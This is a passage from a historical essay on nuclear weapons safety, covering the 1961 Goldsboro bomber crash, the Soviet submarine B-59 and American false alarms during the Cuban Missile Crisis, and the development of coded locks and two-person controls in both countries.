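The Air Force quickly told the press that the bomber had carried two nuclear weapons, and local newspapers printed a statement that both were safe and that there was no radiation hazard. Bickelman thought the Air Force had handled public relations very competently, and noted that the papers dropped the story after some human-interest pieces on the second day. The statement turned out to be right about contamination, but officials made it before anyone had seen Weapon 2's switch. The recovery team did not definitely locate that weapon until late on Friday, three days after the crash, and engineers could not examine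 its parts until Saturday.

In his own summary, Bickelman said that the safety features of both bombs had "behaved in a normal manner", but Jones disagreed in a 1969 memo whose heading included "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". Jones was checking a popular account of the accident. He corrected some of its errors, including a greatly exaggerated yield, but agreed with its main point. He wrote that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had saved the country from a major catastrophe (quoted by the public radio station KVPR, 2013). He also concluded that this model of the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety" for airborne alert (The Commercial Dispatch, *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961*, 2013). The public learned of the memo only in 2013, after Schlosser obtained it through a freedom of information request.

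Bickelman and Jones agreed on which parts had worked. Both wrote that the arm/safe switch had prevented the full operation of Weapon 1. Bickelman counted that as the safety system doing its job, while Jones asked what would have happened if the switch had failed as well. Jones's question is the better one for deciding whether to keep flying such bombs, because the switch working once tells us little about how often it would work.

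Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, took a similar view much earlier. At a meeting with State Department officials in January 1963, he argued against giving commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to the notes, he mentioned crashes in North Carolina and Texas in which a nuclear explosion had been averted "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". He also thought the Soviet Union was probably spending less than the United States to prevent accidental launches, but the passage Wellerstein reproduces from the notes contains no evidence for this.

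Wellerstein points out that if Weapon 1's switch had been at "arm", the bomb's own firing circuit would have detonated the explosive around the core correctly, at many points at almost the same instant, causing a full-yield explosion at ground level. Some sceptics argue that an accident can hardly produce a nuclear explosion because it requires this precise timing. That is a good argument about a bomb that burns or hits the ground hard, and it is the reason designers wanted weapons to be one-point safe, but it does not apply to a bomb set off by its own firing circuit. Wellerstein estimates that the fallout from Weapon 1 could have contaminated tens of thousands of square miles to a hazardous level, with fatal levels over nearly a thousand.

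Weapon 1 was therefore one failure away from a nuclear explosion, but the likelihood of that failure is much less certain. The engineers in the Sandia film mention some 30 incidents in which such switches had operated unintentionally. That record is worrying, but calculating a probability from it would require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long. The switch on Weapon 1 showed no sign of having moved. McNamara's "slightest margin" is a fair description of how few barriers remained, but it cannot be converted into odds. Weapon 2 was further from detonating because its high-voltage battery had not fired, and it could not have detonated without that battery even if its switch had been at "arm".

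### A repair that had not reached the bombs

Engineers had known about the weakness before the crash and had designed a modification, ALT 197, to remove the lanyards and install a new arm/safe switch. When set to "safe", the switch was supposed to keep even the low-voltage battery from starting, so that a bomb torn loose in a crash would have no power. General Power had also complained about the lanyards in 1959, although he wanted an arrangement that better suited SAC's operations.

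Officials approved ALT 197 in January 1960, a year before the accident. Technicians had made three other alterations to each of the Goldsboro bombs but not this one. Modifying many bombs takes time, but SAC could have stopped flying the unmodified ones in the meantime. After the crash, officials took them off duty until technicians could change them. Doing so a year earlier would have left fewer bombs ready, so the delay was at least partly a choice to put readiness first.

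The Sandia analysts J. M. de Montmollin and W. R. Hoagland recommended rapidly installing the new switch on all bombs of this family in the airborne alert force. The repair was worthwhile but imperfect. A few weeks after Goldsboro, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, with bombs that already had the switch. The low-voltage batteries in one of them fired anyway, though the bomb did not detonate. The Defense Atomic Support Agency thought that the impact had probably set off the generator and that a short circuit had carried its pulse around the switch.

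### Why airborne alert continued until 1968

Airborne alert continued after Goldsboro. The crash had killed three airmen and left a hole in a field, but the public knew nothing about the arming sequence inside Weapon 1. Officials who did know could treat it as a fault in one type of bomb, for which a repair was available. Fear of a surprise attack on SAC's bases remained, and in November 1961 SAC began a new series of armed flights called Chrome Dome.

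SAC also seems to have forgotten the accident, or chosen not to remember it. An official SAC history from 1988 said that the alert operation had no incidents until 1966. Sagan cites this as evidence that the command had forgotten several earlier bomber accidents. If so, officers could sincerely describe airborne alert as safe because SAC had not kept the evidence against it.

In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and seven airmen died. The conventional explosive in some of the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the land. Lewis Strauss had warned in 1958 that a crash might do this. Another bomb fell into the Mediterranean, and the search for it took months. Francisco Franco's dictatorship asked the Americans to avoid mentioning nuclear weapons, and American policy was to neither confirm nor deny their presence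 abroad, so Air Force press officers told reporters that they had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb". After the Goldsboro crash, the Air Force had been much more open about what the aircraft was carrying, although not about how close one bomb had come to exploding.

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire near Thule in Greenland, a Danish territory, and crashed onto the ice of a bay. One crew member died, and the bombs broke up and spread radioactive debris. The United States now had a second large clean-up on an ally's territory, and it ended airborne alert that year.

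The Defense Department gave three reasons for ending airborne alert, in a statement that the Center for Defense Information reprinted: accidents, especially those at Palomares and Thule; the rising cost of keeping bombers in the air; and a force of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. The missiles probably made the decision much easier. In 1961, ending airborne alert would have meant relying more on bombers that an attack could destroy on the ground, but by 1968 missiles in silos had taken over some of the bombers' task. Part of the bomber force stayed on alert on the ground.

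Reese states in *DoD nuclear mishaps*, a report for military medical training, that the United States has never had even a partial accidental nuclear detonation. This is true of the crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule, but it doesn't distinguish between their very different dangers. Palomares and Thule caused more visible damage and had more influence on policy, while Goldsboro came closer to a nuclear explosion. Outsiders could see the contaminated soil and the search at sea, but the report describing the single switch at "safe" at Goldsboro was classified.

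Wellerstein doubts that an explosion at Goldsboro would have looked like the start of a war, because a single bomb in North Carolina, with no sign of an approaching bomber, would be a strange way to begin one. An explosion at Thule would have been more dangerous in this respect, because its location would have suggested an attack. The B-52 was there to check on the warning radar, and Sagan pointed out that an explosion of the plane's own bombs could have passed for a Soviet strike on the base.

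## October 1962: the submarine B-59 and American forces on alert

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed nuclear missile sites the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October, and the two countries seemed close to war until Nikita Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. Both leaders wanted a way out by then, but their forces were carrying nuclear weapons in places where neither could follow events. On 27 October the captain of a Soviet submarine, B-59, apparently ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo while American ships surrounded him. American forces also had several near-misses that week.

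Almost all the evidence about what happened inside B-59 comes from the memories of Soviet officers. They began to speak publicly in the 1990s, and they disagree about the main facts.

### Four submarines and their orders

Four diesel submarines, B-4, B-36, B-59 and B-130, left Kola Bay in northern Russia on the night of 1 October. They were to sail secretly to Mariel, near Havana, where the Soviet navy planned a base. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 15 kilotons, close to the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Drent (2003) compared Russian and American accounts with US naval records in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, and writes that these submarines were among the first Soviet units to receive such torpedoes and that a special officer travelled with each one.

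The navy wanted the submarines to stay hidden and to arrive soon after 20 October. They could not easily do both, because a diesel submarine trying to stay hidden makes about five knots, and one crew calculated that it would need twelve to arrive on time. The captain of B-36 wrote in a memoir that he thought the naval planners fully understood the problem and that the political leadership had set the date (Dubivko, *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea*). Storms hid the submarines for most of the crossing, but in the calm, clear weather near Bermuda they met an American force that was already looking for them.

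Sources disagree about when a captain was allowed to fire the nuclear torpedo. The Russian journalist Aleksandr Mozgovoi, who interviewed many of the officers, wrote that this required a special order from the defence minister. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains also had spoken instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. Peter Huchthausen, who served on one of the American destroyers, describes a similar spoken permission in his book *October Fury*, but in imagined dialogue. Later in the book, a captain opens his written instructions and finds the stricter rule. Drent considers the stricter version more credible.

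If both versions are true, a captain who had lost contact with Moscow had to choose between a written rule against firing, which served the "never" side of the always/never problem, and spoken permission to fire, which served the "always" side.

### Heat, silence and practice depth charges

These submarines ran on batteries underwater, and the crew recharged them with diesel engines that needed air. To get it, a submarine had to surface or raise a snorkel, and American aircraft could detect either. The batteries also charged slowly in tropical water because their cooling systems were suited to Arctic seas. On B-36, the engine compartments reached 60 to 65°C, each man got about a cup of water a day, and men on duty often fainted after 15 or 20 minutes.

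Headquarters told the crews almost nothing about the political situation, which they pieced together from American radio. Moscow broadcast to them at a fixed hour, four in the afternoon in the western Atlantic, so a captain had to bring his submarine close to the surface in daylight to listen. After the Americans forced B-36 to the surface, its crew transmitted a report 48 times before Moscow answered.

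Headquarters also misled Dubivko by repeatedly telling him that B-130 was nearby, when it was far away with broken engines. One night he heard an American ship and, thinking it was chasing B-130, deliberately let it follow his own submarine instead. He missed a radio session, could not shake off the pursuit, and eventually had to surface.

The United States had no agreed way to tell a foreign submarine to surface. On 23 October Defense Secretary McNamara instructed the navy to signal with practice depth charges, explosives about the size of a hand grenade. An American ship or aircraft would drop four or five of them, and the submarine was supposed to surface heading east. Kennedy and his advisers discussed the procedure the next morning. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, noted that these were the minutes of "greatest worry to the President" (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet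 Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

Washington sent the procedure to the Soviet government, but it is unclear whether the captains ever heard about it. Huchthausen writes that Moscow relayed it in its submarine broadcast on 25 October, and Drent accepts this. The captains told interviewers that they never received it. They had some reason to say so, since it made their alarm more understandable, but their account is plausible because a submarine hiding at depth during the broadcast would have missed the message.

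The signals were also less gentle than Kennedy's advisers supposed. Captain John Peterson, who had been on one of the destroyers, said at a 2002 conference in Havana that his fellow sailors were frustrated with dropping what seemed like firecrackers. They packed the grenades in cardboard toilet-paper tubes, which held the trigger until the cardboard fell apart deep in the water and the grenades went off next to the submarine. McNamara had assured Kennedy that the navy would use only harmless charges. This was true of the explosive, but the sailors had delayed its detonation without telling McNamara.

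### What happened aboard B-59

On the morning of 27 October, American aircraft found B-59 on the surface in heavy rain, and it dived. Aircraft, helicopters and then three destroyers followed it through the day and dropped charges. After dark, it surfaced among them. Ship's logs and flight reports confirm this much, and also record aircraft shining bright lights on the submarine.

The best-known account of what happened inside comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the group on board monitoring American radio traffic. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, which Mozgovoi published in 2002, places the crisis while the submarine was still underwater. Carbon dioxide had built up and men were falling "like dominoes". Orlov compared the explosions to a sledgehammer striking a metal barrel with the crew inside, and one was much stronger than the rest. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could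 not reach Moscow and thought war might already have begun. He ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then got his anger under control and, after talking to the submarine brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, decided to surface.

Arkhipov gave a different account in Moscow in 1997, in which the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced (Arkhipov, in *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*). An aircraft flew 20 or 30 metres above the bridge, switched on powerful searchlights and opened fire. He said that a captain could have ordered an emergency dive "instinctively", and that once the submarine was underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had fired at it or beside it. But the lights had blinded Savitsky,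 so he could not give orders. When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing wide.

Ryurik Ketov, the captain of B-4, added a third version in a 2012 interview with Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive (2022). Ketov also said that the dangerous moment came while B-59 was on the surface, but in his account Savitsky did give an order. Savitsky thought the war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. A signalman and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down from the bridge, so Savitsky could not get below at once. Arkhipov realized that the Americans were signalling, called him back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

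Two more men from B-59, torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, who worked in navigation, later described the order. According to a Peace News summary of historian Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, both say that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared, then changed his mind and surfaced.

| Source | Where he was | Order to ready the torpedo | Why nothing followed |
|---|---|---|---|
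| Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Given underwater, to the responsible officer | Savitsky calmed down and consulted two officers |
| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Aboard B-59 | Given underwater | Savitsky changed his mind |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge of B-59 | Not mentioned | The lights blinded Savitsky until he saw that the aircraft was firing wide |
| Ketov | Commanding B-4 | Given on the surface | A signalman blocked the way and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |

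These accounts support one another less than the National Security Archive suggests. Orlov, Leonenko and Mikhailov describe an order given before the submarine surfaced, and none of them saw what happened on the bridge afterwards. Ketov was not on B-59, so he must have heard the story from somebody else. Arkhipov was there, but he described a dive that might have happened and never said that Savitsky gave the order. Savitsky died before anyone asked him about it in public.

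There may have been two frightening moments, one underwater and one on the bridge. Officers may instead have changed the location of a single order as they retold the story over the years.

Other details are doubtful too. Arkhipov said that American aircraft fired over 300 shells. Drent rejects Mozgovoi's report that Tracker aircraft fired machine guns into the submarine's wake, because Trackers carried no machine guns and the flight reports record no firing. But in Plokhy's account a Neptune fired tracer, so Drent's objection doesn't settle whether American aircraft fired. The other submarine captains did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order Orlov described. They knew him well, but they were also protecting the reputation of their service.

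Savitsky probably did call for the torpedo at least once. Three of his crew say so, as does Ketov, who was friendly to the navy and had no obvious reason to invent it. It is much less clear how close he came to firing it. In both Orlov's and Ketov's accounts, he ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and he would still have had to order them to fire it.

Firing the torpedo might also have killed everyone aboard B-59, because the targets within range were destroyers very close to the submarine. Drent gives the torpedo a range of 19 kilometres and puts the carrier *Randolph* thirteen miles away, which is at least 21 kilometres.

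### Did three officers vote?

In the popular version of the story, three officers had to agree before B-59 could fire, and Arkhipov voted no after the other two voted yes. The National Interest's *Exposed* gives a variant in which two officers could normally approve a launch, but Arkhipov also had a say because he happened to be aboard. The story became famous in October 2002, when Orlov attended the Havana conference. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, a news report from that week, credits a third officer with preventing an attack and quotes Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world."

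None of the submarine officers' accounts describes a vote. Orlov says Savitsky consulted two officers after regaining control of himself, and Ketov says Arkhipov shouted to Savitsky on the bridge. The reported rules do not require a vote either. If the defence minister had to approve, the three officers could not do so for him. If a captain could fire once the Americans had holed his submarine, he did not need the other two officers' agreement.

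Arkhipov may still have stopped Savitsky from firing the torpedo. He was the brigade's chief of staff and held the same rank as Savitsky, so the captain had good reason to listen to him. But he was on B-59 because the navy had spread the brigade's staff among the four submarines, not because it had planned his presence as a safeguard. The captains of B-36 and B-130 did not have him aboard.

Something similar may have happened on B-130. According to Huchthausen, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The special weapons officer warned him that he could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and then fainted. Shumkov told his men that he never meant to use it, "because we would go up with it if we did."

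If this is true, it complicates the idea that party supervision makes weapons safer. The political officer was there to keep the captain loyal, and the captain responded by making a show of being ready to fight. The rule about headquarters did restrain him, but only because an exhausted man insisted on it. In these accounts, the barriers on both submarines were people and procedures, and the accounts mention no coded lock.

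### What the captains told Moscow

In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow. Arkhipov probably wrote it, since he was to be the main speaker. They described the American forces as a hundred times stronger than their own and reported that a torpedo fired at B-36 had missed. They did not mention any incident on B-59.

This omission cannot prove that Savitsky gave the order, because the report would look the same if nothing had happened. But the commanders were not reluctant to report dramatic events. The torpedo attack on B-36 looks doubtful. Dubivko's memoir describes a noise that moved quickly towards the stern as he dived, which he took at the time to be B-130. He surfaced later partly because he had seen no aggressive action from the ships following him. Reporting an American attack helped explain why the submarines had failed to stay hidden,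 while reporting that a captain had lost his temper with a nuclear weapon aboard would only have brought trouble.

Dubivko's account of his return shows the trouble they could expect. A naval commission questioned him the next day and looked only for broken rules. It accused him of violating instructions that its own chairman had helped to write, although Dubivko could not have reached his position by following them. When the captains reported to the defence ministry, Marshal Andrei Grechko refused to hear about their difficulties and could not understand why a diesel submarine had to charge its batteries every night. The next day the captains heard that Grechko would rather have sunk than surfaced. Admiral Gorshkov, the head of the navy, took their side and wrote that nobody should punish them.

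The Soviet captains had reason to fear their superiors, which fits the regime explanation. But someone at Malmstrom, an American missile base, also hid evidence from investigators after the crisis, though the Soviet captains perhaps had more to lose.

### American forces in the same week

American forces around the world went on higher alert on 22 October, and SAC raised its alert level again two days later. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan found that the alert itself caused several near-misses, because people were rushing, changing their routines and expecting an attack.

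On 27 October, the same day as the B-59 incident, a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft flying from Alaska to the North Pole strayed over the Chukotka peninsula in the Soviet far east. Its pilot was collecting air samples to detect Soviet nuclear tests. He was navigating by the stars, which the northern lights had made hard to see. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters from Alaska took off to protect him. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried air-to-air missiles with nuclear warheads. Sagan points out that a pilot could physically have fired one without a code from anyone else.

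Khrushchev complained to Kennedy about this flight the next day, writing that his forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber. Both governments therefore knew of the intrusion at the time, so it is the best documented of the American cases. The evidence for the others comes mainly from Sagan's work with American military records and interviews.

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California normally launched test missiles over the Pacific. During the crisis SAC put nuclear warheads on missiles there and aimed them at the Soviet Union, but test launches continued on schedule. On 26 October a crew launched an unarmed Atlas missile, and nobody seems to have considered whether the crisis made the test unwise. Sagan worried that Soviet observers who knew about the armed missiles might have mistaken the test for an attack. The Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect a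 launch in 1962, so Soviet leaders probably could not have seen it quickly enough to react. The launch was careless, but probably less dangerous than the U-2 flight.

The Malmstrom case was a worse failure of control. The new Minuteman missiles were supposed to launch only if crews in two separate control centres agreed. Only one centre was ready when the crisis began, but SAC wanted the missiles on alert at once, so officers improvised a way around the two-centre safeguard that let them launch on their own.

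The alert also made small mistakes more dangerous. On the night of 25 October a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had started, but an officer stopped them by driving towards the runway and flashing his lights.

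Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. NORAD waited, and learned that the warning was false partly because the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. The same day, operators at a new radar station in Texas mistook another satellite for missiles. NORAD officers thought at first that this warning had also come from Moorestown, which they trusted more, but neither false alarm led to a launch.

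The American ships hunting the submarines could also have started a fight. On 30 October B-130 released decoys to escape the destroyer *Blandy*. Huchthausen, who was on the bridge, writes that the sonar operators first mistook the decoys for torpedoes and that his captain prepared to fire back. When the submarine surfaced, a sailor pointed one of the destroyer's guns at it, and Shumkov prepared his torpedoes in response.

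### What Washington and Moscow knew

Kennedy knew roughly where the submarines were, but not that they carried nuclear torpedoes. Blanton told the Los Angeles Times that the American military "did not have a clue". When Kennedy approved the signals, he was worried about sinking a submarine or provoking a conventional torpedo attack. He might well have decided differently if he had known about the nuclear torpedoes.

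Two senior officers had told the Soviet leaders in a written report on 25 September that each submarine would carry a nuclear torpedo. But the leaders could not see what was happening aboard, and even the head of the hearing in Moscow seems not to have understood how the submarines worked. Khrushchev ordered his commanders in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. Such an order could not restrain a crew that did not receive it, and the submarines often could not contact Moscow.

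Kennedy was no better informed about some of his own forces. He learned about the U-2 only after it had strayed off course, and the highest officials seem not to have known that the fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear missiles. They also did not know what the officers at Malmstrom had done. Reporters could not observe what happened in the cockpits and launch centres either.

The public on both sides learned of most of these events about 30 years later. Sagan published the American cases in 1993. Mozgovoi published the first article about B-59 in 1995, relying on interviews because the naval records were closed. Arkhipov was furious about the article. In his 1997 talk he called it part of a plan to destroy the armed forces, and he never mentioned his own role in the events.

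## Locks, codes and custody of warheads in both countries

In October 1962, neither the American interceptor pilots in Alaska nor the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 needed a code to fire their nuclear weapons. Over the next two decades, both countries made it much harder for a crew to fire nuclear weapons on its own authority, although both left gaps in their safeguards.

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never problem, distinguishes two ways of controlling nuclear weapons in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Under assertive control, political leaders withhold the weapons, or something needed to use them, from military officers. Under delegative control, leaders give officers working weapons and trust them to obey. Assertive control favours the "never" side of the problem, and delegative control favours the "always" side.

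The United States started with assertive control. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the first bombs and would release them only on the president's order. Commanders who feared a surprise attack wanted the weapons close at hand, and by the end of the 1950s the armed forces held most of them. Civilians could then no longer hold back only the cores, because sealed-pit weapons had their cores built in. Coded locks later let leaders recover some control without taking the weapons back.

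### Two people for every weapon

The two-person rule, formerly Sandia's "two-man rule", also applies to launch controls. Each person must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers had to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

The two-person rule is cheap and works without any message from headquarters, so it reduces readiness very little. It protects well against one disloyal or deranged person, but much less against a common-cause failure, in which both people make the same mistake for the same reason. Two officers in one bunker receive the same messages, and if one concludes from them that war has begun, the other probably will too.

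### How coded locks came to Europe

American law required the United States to keep custody of the weapons it assigned to allied forces in Europe. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases to see how this worked. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, went with them. He saw allied fighters loaded with American bombs and guarded by one young American soldier, who could hardly have stopped the pilots from taking off.

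In 1961, engineers at Sandia showed Congress a prototype of a lock that would keep a weapon from working until someone entered a code. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) calls these early devices "prescribed action links". Officials later changed the name to permissive action links (PALs), which they hoped would sound less restrictive to the armed forces.

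President Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to put locks on them, according to the National Security Archive. American officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one.

In May 1962 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, reviewed the options in a memo attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

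1. to stop a single deranged person;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle;
4. to make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions partly met the first aim. The available locks could not fully achieve the fourth, because thieves might bypass them. He recommended research into weapons that would destroy themselves if anyone tried to bypass the locks.

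Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock with a preset number. Some bombs would temporarily get an ordinary combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The programme had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that soldiers might carry close to the front, where headquarters would have found them hardest to control.

Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the numbers that opened the locks. If necessary, the American officer guarding a weapon could have its number, which would leave the weapon as ready as it was without the lock and under no tighter control. This made the locks easier for commanders to accept, but it also meant that installing them did not determine who could fire the weapons.

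The cheapest of Wiesner's five options cost about $3 million and covered Jupiter missiles and the allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the broadest, which cost about $23 million and covered all the weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. His order did not cover SAC's missiles and bombers in the United States. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records that the work received the highest national priority in March 1963.

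### The Minuteman code

The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they thought the weapons in Europe were safe enough. SAC also disliked locks because the surviving missiles would be useless if a Soviet strike destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for Minuteman until it had a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

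Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later said he had personally made sure that Minuteman got its locks. Bruce Blair told him that SAC had set them all to zeros and that everyone knew the combination. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) quotes McNamara's reply: "I am shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged." When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the zeros, the military replied that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

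Blair had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974 (Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*). Before launching a missile, a crew had to "enable" it, which meant unlocking it electronically so that it would accept the launch command. The code for this came from a panel with eight small numbered wheels. Blair (2015) quotes a manual in force in 1973 that put the wheels at 00000000 "under normal conditions". He also reports that the crew only had to turn a switch and that the launch checklist had no step for entering a code, which suggests that the setting would have been the same in a war as in peacetime.

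In 1977 Strategic Air Command (SAC) replaced the panels in its launch control centres. From then on, crews needed a code that arrived with the launch order, and the 1978 checklist included a step for entering it. SAC's historians, whom Blair quotes, wrote that SAC ended the centres' "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code".

This last piece of evidence is the strongest because it comes from SAC and predates the argument by decades. If SAC had to remove the code in 1977, the crews had it before then, and the lock could not have restrained them, whether or not the code was eight zeros. The case is less well documented for the 1960s, where Blair relies mainly on the absence of unlock codes from earlier checklists.

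Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, objected in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that Blair had confused PALs with other systems for controlling use. He has a point about the terminology, since a PAL is part of the weapon and Minuteman's lock was part of the launch system, but this makes no difference to what the crews could do. Until 1977, the barrier to launch consisted of other people. Even with the code, one crew was not supposed to be able to launch alone, because a second control centre had to agree.

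SAC made the change to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other kept watch. According to Blair, officers had been sleeping on duty for years in violation of the two-person rule, and the Air Force had ignored it. Once SAC officially allowed it, it needed a technical barrier to replace the second officer's watch. Neither Congress nor the press seems to have played any part in this improvement. The defense secretary who had wanted the locks did not know for decades how little they had done.

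Locks on the missiles also did not reduce the pressure on a president to launch. Blair (2014) argues that SAC's planners relied so heavily on launch on warning to destroy the main Soviet targets that a president could not realistically wait out an attack. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch" under attack. A president could therefore have rather weak control over the war plan even when the launch crews were tightly controlled.

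### Submarines and the Pershing II

The Navy had a better case against coded locks than SAC did. A submarine has to stay hidden, radio contact with it is unreliable, and it is most valuable after an attack has destroyed the headquarters on land. Stevens writes that for surface ships, the Navy long insisted on a physical safeguard, a removable part for each weapon that the local commander kept until the decision to fire. But the Navy considered this "intolerable" for missile submarines because the practice would reduce readiness. Several members of a submarine's crew had to act together to launch, but they did not need a code from outside until the 1990s.

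A safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile with three warheads, found that a knowledgeable crew member could cause an unauthorized launch. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Stevens's history, Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission thought the Navy's proposed changes were inadequate, and Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, agreed. The Navy then had to make changes across the fleet that cost millions of dollars.

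Stevens had a similar dispute with the Army in the 1980s over the Pershing II, a missile for Western Europe. To reduce human error, the Army wanted its crews to practise with computerized countdowns that ran almost to the moment of launch. Stevens feared that someone could turn an exercise into a real launch, and he formally dissented. An Army captain who had worked at Sandia solved the problem with a safety device on the missile's first stage that needed a coded signal.

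Although the public knew nothing about the Polaris review at the time, it worked as a form of external review because Shay did not answer to the Navy and could object without risking his career.

### Soviet custody and the General Staff

Soviet leaders relied on physical separation for longer. In the early years the security service and the nuclear industry ministry kept warheads away from the units that would fire them. The Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate took over storage around the end of the 1950s, though Western accounts differ on how long the security service, by then the KGB, continued to guard the warheads. The directorate had its own chain of command. This applied the idea of the two-person rule to whole organizations, because a missile commander who wanted to start a war on his own would have needed the directorate's specialists to bring him the warheads.

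Storing warheads separately was little disadvantage to the Soviet Union while its forces were slow to prepare. Its early long-range missiles took hours to get ready, and its bombers did not normally stand by with nuclear weapons aboard. In the later 1960s it began to keep many missiles in silos with their warheads attached, ready to fire within minutes. It then lost much of the protection of separate storage, as the United States had when it adopted sealed pits.

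In *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), Blair writes that the General Staff, the Soviet military high command, held the codes that crews needed to launch missiles. The General Staff could also launch missiles in silos by remote command, without the crews. Blair thought Soviet safeguards against unauthorized launch were stricter than American ones.

Soviet controls were much weaker where Moscow could not keep warheads and crews apart. The submarine B-59 carried both a nuclear torpedo and the officer responsible for it. In Cuba, Soviet troops stored the warheads for medium-range missiles away from the launchers. But they also had dozens of warheads for short-range weapons, and these had no coded locks to stop the local commander from using them, so control depended on his obeying Moscow.

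The Soviet system was good at restraining colonels but offered much less protection against the generals and ministers above them. Political leaders had to give permission for a launch, but the General Staff had the codes, so the party's control ultimately depended on the generals waiting for permission. During the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters cut President Gorbachev's communications while he was on holiday in Crimea. One of the plotters was the defence minister, who had his own terminal for authorizing a launch.

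### Did distrust produce tighter control?

The main barriers to a crew acting without orders changed as follows.

| Weapons | Early 1960s | 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| American weapons in Europe | American guards | Coded locks |
| Minuteman missiles | A second crew in another centre | A second crew, and a code sent with the order |
| American missile submarines | Several crew members acting together | Several crew members acting together |
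| Soviet land-based missiles | Warheads stored apart | Codes held by the General Staff |
| Soviet missile submarines | Officers aboard | Codes held by the General Staff |

By the 1980s the Soviet Union probably had tighter control over its crews than the United States did, especially at sea, as the regime explanation would predict. Democratic civilian oversight had achieved less. President Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, but Strategic Air Command crews had their own code for years without the defense secretary's knowledge.

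However, Soviet control in 1962 was no tighter on B-59 or in Cuba, although the party was just as suspicious then. Leaders who wanted weapons far from home had to trust the officers who went with them. Separate storage was also easy because the missiles were slow to prepare for launch, which had nothing to do with the regime. By the time Moscow had missiles it could launch quickly, engineers knew how to build coded locks.

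The American pattern suggests that controls depended on whom leaders distrusted. Kennedy's government moved fastest to lock weapons that an ally might seize. It trusted American submariners, who went without such locks for another three decades. Soviet leaders distrusted their own officers and so applied assertive control more widely. A one-party state may be more likely to have this kind of distrust, but the United States, a democracy, also acted on it in Europe.

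### Telling the other side about locks

The United States had a reason to want good locks on Soviet weapons, because an unauthorized Soviet launch would have killed Americans just as an authorized one would. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea of coded locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He explained their purpose without revealing how to defeat them.

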